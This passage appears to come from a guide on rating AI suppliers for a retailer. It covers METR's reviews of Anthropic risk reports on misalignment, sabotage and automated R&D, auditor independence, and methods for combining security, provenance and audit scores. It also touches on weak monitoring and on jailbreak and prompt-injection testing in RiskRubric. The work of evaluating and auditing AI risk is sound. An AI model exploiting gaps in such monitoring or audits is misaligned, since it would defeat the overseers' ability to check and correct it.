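Which changes are material depends on the claim. Credit for a behavioural test should end when the model's weights, filters, standing instructions or tools change. Credit for a governance claim lasts longer, but should end after a takeover or a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. They suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews for slow-moving matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring for things that change daily. A behavioural test of a hosted model without a fixed version name should score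 at most 1, because the model may change without anyone noticing.

Documents also change after review. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, and promised another if changes in the public version materially affected METR's opinions. The rater should record the document's version and the review date.

When credit for an audit expires, the entry should become "no current audit". Expiry isn't a failure, and scoring it as one would penalize suppliers that update their models to fix faults. How audit credit affects an overall rating depends on the rule for combining factors.

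### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

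A rater needs two fields to score this audit because the reviewers reached different conclusions about two questions. They did not think the risk was high, but they doubted Anthropic's safeguards. In a single field, "pass" would give Anthropic credit for those safeguards, "fail" would suggest that the reviewers thought the risk was high, and readers would take half credit to mean a mediocre result.

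| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, as of July 2026 |
| Reviewers' conclusion | Tentative agreement |
| Main reason | Limited capabilities |
| Company's supporting argument | Inadequate for ruling out misalignment |
| Monitoring | Apparently weaker than the public evidence suggested |
| Depth | 1: the reviewers read Anthropic's internal report and nothing else |
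| Independence | 1: Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| Expires | When Anthropic uses a substantially more capable model |

If the rater's software allows only one value, "inconclusive" is the least misleading choice, with a note that the reviewers tentatively agreed about the July models. Anthropic's controls should get no credit from this review.

The conclusion has an expiry condition because of the reasoning behind it. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, a more capable successor may not be safe, even if the company keeps every safeguard unchanged. By the time METR published the review on 20 October, it had already evaluated two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A buyer using either would need to check whether the reasoning still applied.

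METR has reached similar split conclusions before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of their limited capabilities. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), it agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate to show this. METR said Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

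On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In all four of these reviews, METR assessed the same company and agreed that the risk was low, but raised serious doubts about the case for it. A rater who recorded only the conclusions would count four passes and miss both the doubts and the shared source.

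A review of catastrophic misalignment gives the shoe retailer almost no evidence about whether its assistant will quote the right returns policy or leak a customer's address, so it scores 0 for scope on those claims.

### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

Suppliers pay for most SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, just as companies pay for audits of their accounts. The supplier has the money and benefits from the result, and many audits wouldn't happen without its payment. But auditors know that a supplier can take its business elsewhere after a harsh report.

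A supplier can also hire several auditors and show customers only the best result. Suppose it hires three who work independently and are each as lenient as the one in the earlier example. An unsound supplier then has a 94% chance of getting at least one pass, and a sound supplier is almost certain to get one. If every supplier did this, a published pass would leave a 19% chance of unsoundness, barely below the original 20%. With three strict audits, the chance would be 11%, compared with 5% for one. The pass loses its value because buyers don't see the failures, even if every auditor is honest.

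Buyers can address this without waiting for new institutions. In its contract, the retailer can require the supplier to list every relevant audit it began in the past two years, including unfinished ones, and who paid for each. The supplier could still lie, but that would breach the contract.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose an oversight body modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would handle accreditation and funding. AI companies that signed a White House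 accord in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, claims that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter accreditation rules.

An auditor can depend on a supplier that doesn't pay it. METR did its September evaluations of Claude without pay, but it couldn't have done them without Anthropic's permission. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority over the company that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

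Staff also move between AI developers and the organizations that assess them. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote in September that he had left Anthropic two weeks earlier and would soon join METR. He didn't say that he would assess his former employer, and he is openly critical of the industry. Still, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves like this, in either direction. A strict rule would make it harder for auditors to hire experts, because many of the people who know how these systems work learned it at the companies that build them.

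Gyges is right about authority but probably goes too far on independence. A reviewer that Anthropic controlled would hardly have called the company's argument "far from adequate". METR's record is stronger evidence for its independence than its social connections are against it, though neither shows what METR would do if Anthropic threatened to end its access. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Sizov reported that it also compares the new arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't order its examiners to leave.

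Anthropic could have vetoed the review of 20 October, but the terms for publication have since improved. Under the new terms that Sizov quotes, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what the missing evidence concerns, which is much better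 than an unmarked omission, but they can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, considers this kind of checking essential. She argues that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, so investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. For a rater, this means recording what the reviewer saw separately from how much of it outsiders can examine. METR's November assessment would score well on the first and poorly on the second.

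GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. Regular reports would make selective publication harder because readers would notice a missing one. Independent funding would address the auditor's fear of losing a paying client. The auditor would still need a law, or a contract that the company can't cancel after a bad report, to have the right to enter a company that wants it to leave.

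## Combining security, provenance and audit evidence into one rating

The retailer may have three kinds of evidence about a supplier, but a purchasing form often has room for only one rating. Whoever fills in the form needs a rule for combining the evidence, and the choice of rule can determine which supplier gets the contract.

### Two suppliers and a reversed ranking

Suppose two suppliers offer the retailer rival embedding models. The rater scores both from 0 to 100 on each of three factors, where higher is better. The audit score is the share of the supplier's main claims that outsiders have confirmed, after the rater discounts weak or outdated audits.

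| Factor | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 80 | 55 |
| Provenance | 30 | 85 |
| Audit | 70 | 20 |

Raters usually combine the three scores with a weighted average. For example, supplier A might score 80 for security, 30 for provenance and 70 for audit, while supplier B scores 55, 85 and 20. With weights of 40% for security, 30% for provenance and 30% for audit, A gets 62 and B gets 53.5. A rater who cares more about provenance might use weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. Then A gets 52.5 and B gets 61.25, so their order reverses even though their individual scores are the same.

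The reversal shows that the evidence alone doesn't settle which supplier is better. A scores higher on security and audit, B scores higher on provenance, and the weights determine how much of one the buyer would give up for another. A point of provenance is worth three quarters of a point of security under the first weights and two points under the second. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) calls weights "essentially value judgements". It adds that in an average they work as rates of exchange, because a surplus on one factor can offset a deficit on another.

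A leads if provenance gets less than about 41% of the total weight and security and audit split the rest equally. The retailer can therefore choose without setting exact weights, by deciding whether provenance deserves more or less than that share.

Using equal weights, which would give A 60 and B 53.3, is still a judgement that a point on any factor is worth the same as a point on any other. Factors can also end up with unequal weights by accident. If six of the ten equally weighted questions in a questionnaire concern security, security has 60% of the weight.

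A factor's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. Erfan and colleagues' completeness scores for Hugging Face models ranged only from 46.6 to 68.7. If a rater used those scores for provenance with a weight of 30%, they would separate the best- and worst-documented models by only 6.6 points in the combined rating. A security score with the same weight could separate models by 30 points if it used the full 100-point scale. The rater can rescale the provenance scores to cover a wider range, but should disclose this because it has the same effect as raising their weight.

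If one supplier scores at least as well as another on every factor, it won't rank lower under any set of weights.

### Averages, minimums and vetoes

Any average can hide a serious weakness, as Endor Labs' score can. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) scores "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, from 0 to 3 on five kinds of risk. A formula weights the scores, adds them and converts the total to a scale of 0 to 10, on which anything up to 3.9 is "benign". A skill that scores 3 for both instruction hijacking and access to sensitive data, and 0 for the other three risks, would get (2 × 3 + 1.5 × 3) / 2.7, or 3.9, and be rated "benign". A skill that scores no higher than 2 on any of the five can get 4.8 and be rated "suspicious". The formula also treats ordinal levels as quantities, which causes the same problems as multiplying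 likelihood by impact.

Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), combines up to 19 checks on a software project into a weighted average. Critical checks have a weight of 10, high-risk ones 7.5, medium ones 5 and low ones 2.5. In the documentation's sample results, a project scores 10 for having no known vulnerabilities and 0 for having no security policy. The sample's overall score is 7.9, but leaving out three inconclusive checks and applying the published weights to the other 13 gives 5.4. The sample probably mixes results from different versions. Readers can notice the mismatch only because the individual scores and the weights are both public.

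OpenSSF warns that the total score does not show which practices a project follows, and that it changes as new checks are added to the tool. For buyers with a specific requirement, OpenSSF offers "probes", each of which tests a single condition, such as whether the owner has archived the project.

A geometric mean reduces the problem because it multiplies the factors, so a very low score lowers the total more. With the 40/30/30 weights, A falls from 62 to 57.3 and B from 53.5 to 46.3. This gives suppliers a stronger reason to fix their worst factor, but it doesn't prevent the reversal. Only a zero on a factor guarantees the lowest rating, and then the total may not show which factor caused it. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) gives an example in which one case fails completely on environmental measures and another on social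 ones, and both get zero and tie for last place.

The minimum rule uses only the lowest score, so A gets 30 and B gets 20. It needs no weights, and a high score can't offset a low one. But it compares A's provenance with B's audits, so the rater has to believe that 30 on one scale is better than 20 on the other. Most improvements also leave the rating unchanged. B could raise its security from 55 to 95 and still be rated 20.

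A veto rejects a supplier that meets a stated condition, whatever its other scores. Good candidates are confirmed malicious code in a file that the buyer would load, a licence that forbids the buyer's use, and a legal ban. There must be reliable evidence that the condition is met, and a scanner warning alone isn't enough. Vetoes based on minimum scores are harder to defend because the result depends on where the minimum is set. A minimum of 25 on every factor would reject only B, while a minimum of 35 would reject both suppliers.

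| Rule | A | B | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, 40/30/30 | 62 | 53.5 | Strength on one factor makes up for weakness on another |
| Weighted average, 25/50/25 | 52.5 | 61.25 | As above, for a buyer who values provenance more |
| Geometric mean, 40/30/30 | 57.3 | 46.3 | Strength makes up for weakness only in part |
| Geometric mean, 25/50/25 | 47.4 | 53.1 | As above, for a buyer who values provenance more |
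| Minimum | 30 | 20 | Every part has to work |
| Veto below 25 on any factor | Passes | Rejected | The buyer won't accept the condition at any price |
| Separate scores | 80, 30, 70 | 55, 85, 20 | The factors measure different things |

Raters can also use different rules for different parts of a rating. *KYA* (2026), which scores the risk of AI agents, takes the highest value for provenance but adds up the parts of "blast radius", the damage an agent could do. It gives reasons for each choice, which is better than applying one formula out of habit.

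The name of a rule that combines minimums and averages can mislead. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers both a mean and a "worst-case" score for the same tests. The worst-case score averages a model's lowest scores on each test item. Suppose a model scores 90 and 20 on two versions of one item, and 90 on both versions of another. The mean is 72.5 and the worst-case score is 55, even though the model's lowest score is 20.

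### Reporting the factors separately

Security, provenance and audit scores measure different things. The security score mostly measures the strength of controls, and the provenance score measures disclosure. The audit score measures how well outside evidence supports the other two, so adding it to them makes little sense.

The separate scores are more useful to the retailer. A has good security, much of it confirmed by outsiders, but poor records. B has middling security and detailed but largely self-reported records. The retailer could therefore ask A for documents and B for an outside check, which it would not know to do from the combined ratings of 62 and 53.5 alone.

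SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software from tampering, doesn't combine its levels into an overall grade. It has one set of levels for how a supplier builds software and another for how it manages source code. Its designers add a new set only as a last resort, typically for threats unrelated to those the existing sets cover.

There is still a reasonable case for combining the three scores into one. A company with 400 suppliers has to decide which to review first, and employees who see three separate scores will weigh them differently without recording how. If the weights are published, people can at least challenge them. The OECD handbook argues that the lack of an objective way to set weights doesn't invalidate an index, provided the whole process is transparent.

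When a rating's weights are transparent, readers can work out how a provider scored on its components. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one provider 9% for its method of modelling risks. Defining the method precisely counts for 70% of that score, and the provider got zero for it, so it earned 9 of the remaining 30 points, or 30%.

The total score is probably most useful for deciding which models to review first. Buyers should base the purchase decision on the separate scores and any vetoes.

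### Huang, Halak and Kang's rules for attack feasibility

A rater can also combine evidence without averaging it. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) uses fixed rules to judge how feasible each known attack is, based on evidence about controls.

An assessor first scores up to 62 controls from 0 to 3, using each control's description of what earns each level. For example, a software bill of materials scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if someone made it by hand, 2 if a tool generates it and 3 if it is also signed. Model provenance scores 0 if it is untracked, 1 if stated, 2 if documented and 3 if cryptographically signed. Supplier checks score 0 if there are none, 1 for questionnaires, 2 for tracked reviews and 3 for periodic re-reviews.

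The next step combines controls into mitigations, or defences. The list of mitigations comes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. For each mitigation, the framework's policy names mandatory controls, which nothing can replace, and alternatives, any of which will do. The strength of the mitigation is

min(lowest mandatory score, highest alternative score).

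If there are no mandatory controls or no alternatives, the missing part counts as 3.

Suppose a mitigation against tampered models has two mandatory controls, published file hashes (scored 1) and pinned versions (scored 3). Its alternative controls are vulnerability scanning (2) and a software bill of materials (1). The lowest mandatory score is 1 and the highest alternative score is 2, so the mitigation scores 1.

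| Change | Lowest mandatory | Highest alternative | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Raise either alternative to 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Raise hashes to 2 by signing them | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Raise hashes to 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Raise hashes and one alternative to 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only better hashes can raise the mitigation score above 1. Averaging the four controls would give credit for the wrong improvement, because a signed bill of materials would raise the average from 1.75 to 2.25 while the hashes stayed just as weak.

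In the last step, rules turn the mitigations for each attack technique into a feasibility level, where 3 is the most feasible. The policy divides a technique's mitigations into core ones, which block its main mechanism, and optional ones, which add protection. The program checks the rules in order and uses the first one that applies.

| Order | Condition | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any core mitigation is 0 | 3 |
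| 2 | Any core mitigation is 1, or any optional one is 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Any core mitigation is 2, or any optional one is 1 | 1 |
| 4 | None of the above | 0 |

If the mitigation in the example is core and all the other mitigations score 3, the attack's feasibility is 2. Signing the hashes lowers it to 1. It falls to 0 if the hashes and an alternative both score 3. The system's owner sets the impact of each attack separately, also from 0 to 3.

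### Tests on five projects

Huang and colleagues tried the method on five open-source AI projects. They scored only the 15 of 62 controls that could leave evidence in a public code repository, and counted missing evidence as 0. Those 15 didn't include model provenance or supplier checks, so the tests provide little evidence about combining those with security.

The 15 controls were relevant to 54 attack techniques. The researchers set every impact to 2, multiplied it by each technique's feasibility and added the results into a summary index with a maximum of 324 (54 techniques × feasibility of 3 × impact of 2). They then recalculated the index as if eight controls, including version pinning, vulnerability scanning and incident response, had been raised to 3.

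| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at feasibility 3 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

The index fell for every project, but the worst case didn't change. Each project still had many techniques at feasibility 3, because the eight improvements left out core defences such as access control and limits on the number of requests.

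A falling total can mislead. The index for KServe, a system for running AI models, dropped by 14 because seven techniques moved from feasibility level 1 to 0, but none of the 28 techniques at levels 2 and 3 moved. The index treats a step from 1 to 0 as equal to a step from 3 to 2, which isn't justified because the levels only rank feasibility. Huang and colleagues call the index a heuristic and rely more on the number of techniques at each level.

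They also added automatic generation of a software bill of materials and an automatic code check to copies of KServe and vLLM. In each project, one technique moved from 1 to 0. The result is modest, but it shows that the method responds to evidence in the code as well as to edited scores.

Dividing controls into mandatory ones and alternatives is a judgement, so the researchers tried two other versions of the policy. When every control was mandatory, all five projects scored 324 before and after the improvements. Each minimum covered so many controls that one was always weak, so the rating could no longer distinguish a careful project from a careless one. When every control was an alternative, KServe fell from 192 to 172 and Cassava Example from 324 to 248, and the five projects kept the same order as under the original policy.

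Huang and colleagues then used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check the rules for every possible combination of scores. It proved 302 separate statements. Of these, 86 show that values stay between 0 and 3, 54 that every combination produces a result, 108 that the program applies the rules in the stated order, and 54 that improving a control never makes an attack more feasible.

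These proofs are valuable because a rating that worsened when a supplier improved would encourage bad security, but they establish only that the rules are consistent. A policy that made the wrong controls mandatory, or an assessor's mistaken score, could still pass all 302. Huang and colleagues state that the method doesn't estimate how often attacks happen or predict incident rates. Only a comparison with real incidents could show whether its levels have predictive value.

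### Shared models and correlated failures

Even a good rating for each component can miss the risk that several fail together. Suppose the retailer's four AI tools (the customer assistant, an email sorter, a translator and a fraud checker) all use one hosted model, which has a 5% chance of a serious failure this year. If nothing else can stop the tools, there is a 5% chance that all four fail together. If each tool had its own model with the same 5% risk and the failures were independent, the chance would be 0.05⁴, or about 0.0006%, which is 1/8,000 of the risk with a shared model.

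The expected number of failed tools is 0.2 in both cases, and sharing lowers the chance that at least one tool fails from 18.5% to 5%. But with sharing, all four tools fail together, and a retailer that can manage for a day without its translator may not manage without all four. The average of the tools' ratings would be the same in both cases.

Even a small shared cause can account for most of the risk that all the tools fail together. Suppose each of four tools has a 5% chance of failing, and one percentage point of that comes from a common cause, such as the same cloud provider. The chance that all four fail is then about 1%, which is 1,600 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

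The same arithmetic applies to layers of defence. If the assistant's two filters each miss 5% of attacks independently, 0.25% get past both. If both filters use the same model with the same settings, an attack that gets past the first will probably get past the second, so close to 5% get past both. A rater who gives credit for two filters should check that they are different.

Having several suppliers doesn't guarantee independence. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes a report from Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes concentration risk from correlation risk. Concentration risk comes from relying on the same provider, perhaps without knowing it. Correlation risk comes from systems that make the same mistake while working normally because they respond alike, for instance after being trained on similar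 data. The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and identifies possible exposures without measuring how often such failures happen.

An inventory can reveal concentration. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), 161 base models accounted for 98,436 of the 109,211 models analysed, or 90.1%. Correlation between models is harder to measure. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) found that estimates of excessive agreement between models can almost disappear when the analyst changes the assumptions about how independent models would behave. For example, two models may fail on the same questions only because those questions are hard. A rater who reports a correlation should therefore state the baseline assumptions and the models and questions used.

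A common cause of failure can also be legal. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company took both offline to comply. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the shutdown applied worldwide. Products built on those models lost access at the same time, regardless of their security scores. Lawfare reported in October that access had returned on 1 July.

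Sometimes nobody outside the suppliers can tell whether outages at different suppliers had a common cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that their providers identified no common cause. A retailer that keeps one of these services as a backup for another should record their independence as unknown.

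### Passing a weakness from parent to child

Raters also need a rule for how a component's dependencies affect its rating. Under SLSA they have no effect, so a program can have a high build level even if it includes a library with no level. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that requiring every dependency to reach the same level would force the industry to start at the far end of each supply chain, often with the least risky component, and would block progress everywhere else. Rating each component separately is a sensible way to encourage suppliers to improve, but a buyer who sees only the program's level may assume that it covers the whole product.

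Giving each model its parent's worst score would be too harsh, because some weaknesses disappear when a developer changes the file. Nguyen and colleagues found that four of the 24 models fine-tuned from the popular sentiment classifier had moved to the safetensors format, while the other 20 had kept the older one. If the warning about the classifier's PyTorch file is right, those four no longer carry that hazard in their weights files. However, a backdoor learned in training could survive both the format change and the fine-tuning.

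The rater should therefore use the type of weakness to decide whether a derivative inherits it from its parent model. A file hazard applies if the derivative still uses the file, a licence restriction applies unless the owner has lifted it, and a possible backdoor applies until someone has tested for it. Nguyen and colleagues found that 43 of the 419 derivatives of the flagged models they studied had warnings of their own, but that count may be too low because nobody had scanned most of the sentiment classifier's derivatives.

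### Testing the rating with other weights and answers

Sensitivity analysis means changing the choices behind a rating to see whether the rating changes. The OECD handbook recommends varying the set of indicators, the method for filling in missing data, the scaling method, the weights and the rule for combining the scores.

The rater might let each weight vary from 20% to 60%, with the three adding up to 100%. Supplier A's total then ranges from 48 to 68 and supplier B's from 40 to 66. The large overlap makes the comparison look less certain than it is, because the same weights always apply to both suppliers. If every permitted combination of weights counts equally, A leads in about 76% of them. This percentage describes how much the ranking depends on the buyer's priorities, not the probability that A is safer, and it would change with a different permitted range.

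Unknown answers may matter more than weights. Suppose the provenance score covers 20 fields. A has six satisfactory fields, four bad ones and ten unknown, so its score of 30 could rise to 80. B has 17 satisfactory fields and three bad ones. If four of A's unknown fields turned out to be satisfactory, its provenance score would be 50 and it would lead under both original sets of weights, by 62.5 to 61.25 in the closer case. If all ten were satisfactory, it would lead under every combination in the range. The retailer would therefore do better to ask A for the missing records than to debate the weights.

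The choice of rule deserves the same treatment. In the examples in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, changing the weights altered the ranking about as much as changing the rule did. A statistical review of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) found that weights, structure and the type of average all mattered, particularly for countries in the middle of the ranking. Suppliers in the middle of a ranking are likewise the ones to check before a small difference decides a contract.

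Some tools let readers do this themselves. The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* combines a model's safety score *s* with its capability *c*, using a weight *w* that the reader sets:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*.

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets a rating of 80 when *w* is 0, 56.6 when it is 0.5 and 40 when it is 1. A reader who changes *w* with the slider can see that the model's rating depends on whether capability should count as a risk.

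### A report format for the rating

A useful report fits on one page and lets another rater recalculate the total. For the two suppliers, it could look like this.

| Entry | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Item rated | Embedding model, full commit hash | Embedding model, full commit hash |
| Date of rating | 5 December 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
| Expires | New version, or 5 June 2027 | New version, or 5 June 2027 |
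| Vetoes | None apply | None apply |
| Security | 80 | 55 |
| Provenance | 30 | 85 |
| Audit | 70 | 20 |
| Unknowns | 10 of 20 provenance fields; score could reach 80 | None |
| Weights | 40/30/30, set by the security team before scoring | Same |
| Total | 62 | 53.5 |
| Range with weights of 20–60% | 48–68 | 40–66 |
| Range with unknowns included | 48–78 | 40–66 |
| Ranking | Leads in 76% of weightings | Leads in 24% |
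| Shared components | Same parent model as the assistant's first filter | None found |
| Rules used | Version 1.3, with file hash | Version 1.3, with file hash |

Unknowns are listed in a separate row so that they aren't mistaken for bad answers. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposed bill of materials for AI agents, lets suppliers mark fields as unknown or not applicable, because a format that required them to disclose every secret would fail in practice. Its score is meant to help sort agents and show the sources of risk, while an expert makes the final judgement.

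The rater should set the weights before seeing the scores, or they could easily choose weights that favour a preferred supplier. The row for shared components stays outside the total because its importance depends on what else the retailer uses. A's model might be a poor choice for this retailer but suit a company with a different filter.

The last row follows Huang and colleagues, who record an identifier and a hash for the full set of rules behind each assessment. If A's total has risen to 70 by June, the retailer can check whether the rules changed.

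## Checking whether a rating is repeatable and hard to game

A published formula lets the retailer recalculate supplier A's total of 62 from its three factor scores, but it doesn't show whether another rater would have given A the same 80 for security.

To check whether a rating is repeatable, two raters can score the same evidence independently, which tests whether the instructions are clear. One rater can also score it again a month later to test their own consistency. A buyer can compare rival ratings of the same supplier, which may disagree even if each is repeatable. A rating can pass these checks and still be wrong, because raters may share a mistake and suppliers may learn what earns points.

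### Agreement between raters

Suppose two members of the retailer's security team each sort the same 100 components into "accept" and "review", and they agree on 80. Some of that agreement is luck. If each accepted 50 components at random, they would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, so the two raters achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

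The same 80% agreement can mean much less when most components are acceptable. If each rater accepts 90 of the 100, chance agreement is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa is about −0.11. Both raters accept 80 components, and each sends ten to review that the other accepts. They don't agree on any component that needs review, which is the decision that matters most.

For ordinal scores, weighted kappa treats a 2 and a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 and a 3. The rater has to choose how much smaller and should publish the choice.

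*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas from 0.865 to 0.895 for two reviewers who independently classified 730 recommendations on how to evaluate AI. That is very good agreement, but classifying recommendations is probably easier than judging whether a supplier's access controls are adequate. The two researchers who scored the Foundation Model Transparency Index agreed 89.4% of the time, which would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.75 to 0.8, depending on how many points they awarded.

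Calculating agreement between raters requires their individual scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) recommends measures suited to larger panels, such as Krippendorff's alpha, but its researchers couldn't use them because they hadn't kept each panel member's scores. The paper also warns that very similar scores on unrelated qualities may indicate a halo effect, in which a rater who likes a supplier marks it highly on everything.

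The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) has a similar limitation. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so a published C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F.

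SaferAI, another nonprofit, scores the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that one researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth. Two colleagues then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The review probably caught mistakes, but reviewers who have seen a score may be reluctant to move far from it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent scorers would be. But the team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone who doubts a score can repeat the work.

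### Scoring the same evidence again

To measure a rater's consistency, the evidence has to stay the same. This is harder than it sounds, because suppliers revise their documents.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification*, a scoring sheet from July 2025, uses criteria that match SaferAI's. It gives Meta 33% for identifying risks and xAI 5%, while SaferAI's later paper gives Meta 23% and xAI 22%. xAI had replaced its draft framework with a final one in August 2025, which may explain its rise. Meta had also updated its framework in July. Without rescoring the old documents, nobody can tell how much of either change came from the companies and how much from the scoring.

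The same problem affects trends in the AI Safety Index. DeepSeek scored 0.37 out of 4.3 in the July 2025 edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), 1.02 in December and 0.47 in July 2026. The company may have improved and then got worse, but the evidence, indicators and panel also changed. The institute could separate these effects by asking the current panel to regrade a few companies from the previous edition's evidence, with the old grades hidden.

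Letter grades can make small changes look important. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December to 2.28 in July 2026, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the results table, although the accompanying text still gives C+. A 0.03 difference is too small to matter to a buyer, especially when nobody outside the institute knows how much the experts disagreed.

Automated test results vary because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and outsiders often can't repeat the tests to find out by how much. In an analysis of more than 100,000 published test results, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than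 the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

### RiskRubric and the threshold of 75

RiskRubric rates AI models automatically. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched it with the security company Noma Security in September 2025. Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) describes the rating's six "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. RiskRubric runs more than 1,000 reliability tests and more than 200 attacks on each model. The attacks include jailbreaks, which try to talk the model out of its restrictions, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text the model reads. RiskRubric also scans code, reviews documentation, checks for leaks of private data and tests for harmful content.

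A model gets a score from 0 to 100 for each pillar, and the weighted average becomes a letter grade from A to F. The grade combines quite different quantities, since the transparency score mostly measures disclosure and the security score measures how well a model resists attacks.

In September 2025, total scores ran from 47 to 94, with a median of 81, and 54% of models got an A or a B. The launch post suggested that buyers could set a minimum score, "e.g. 75", to keep weak models out of their products. Its only support for this was the distribution of scores, in which most models clustered near the top, a weaker group scored between 50 and 67, and 75 fell between the two.

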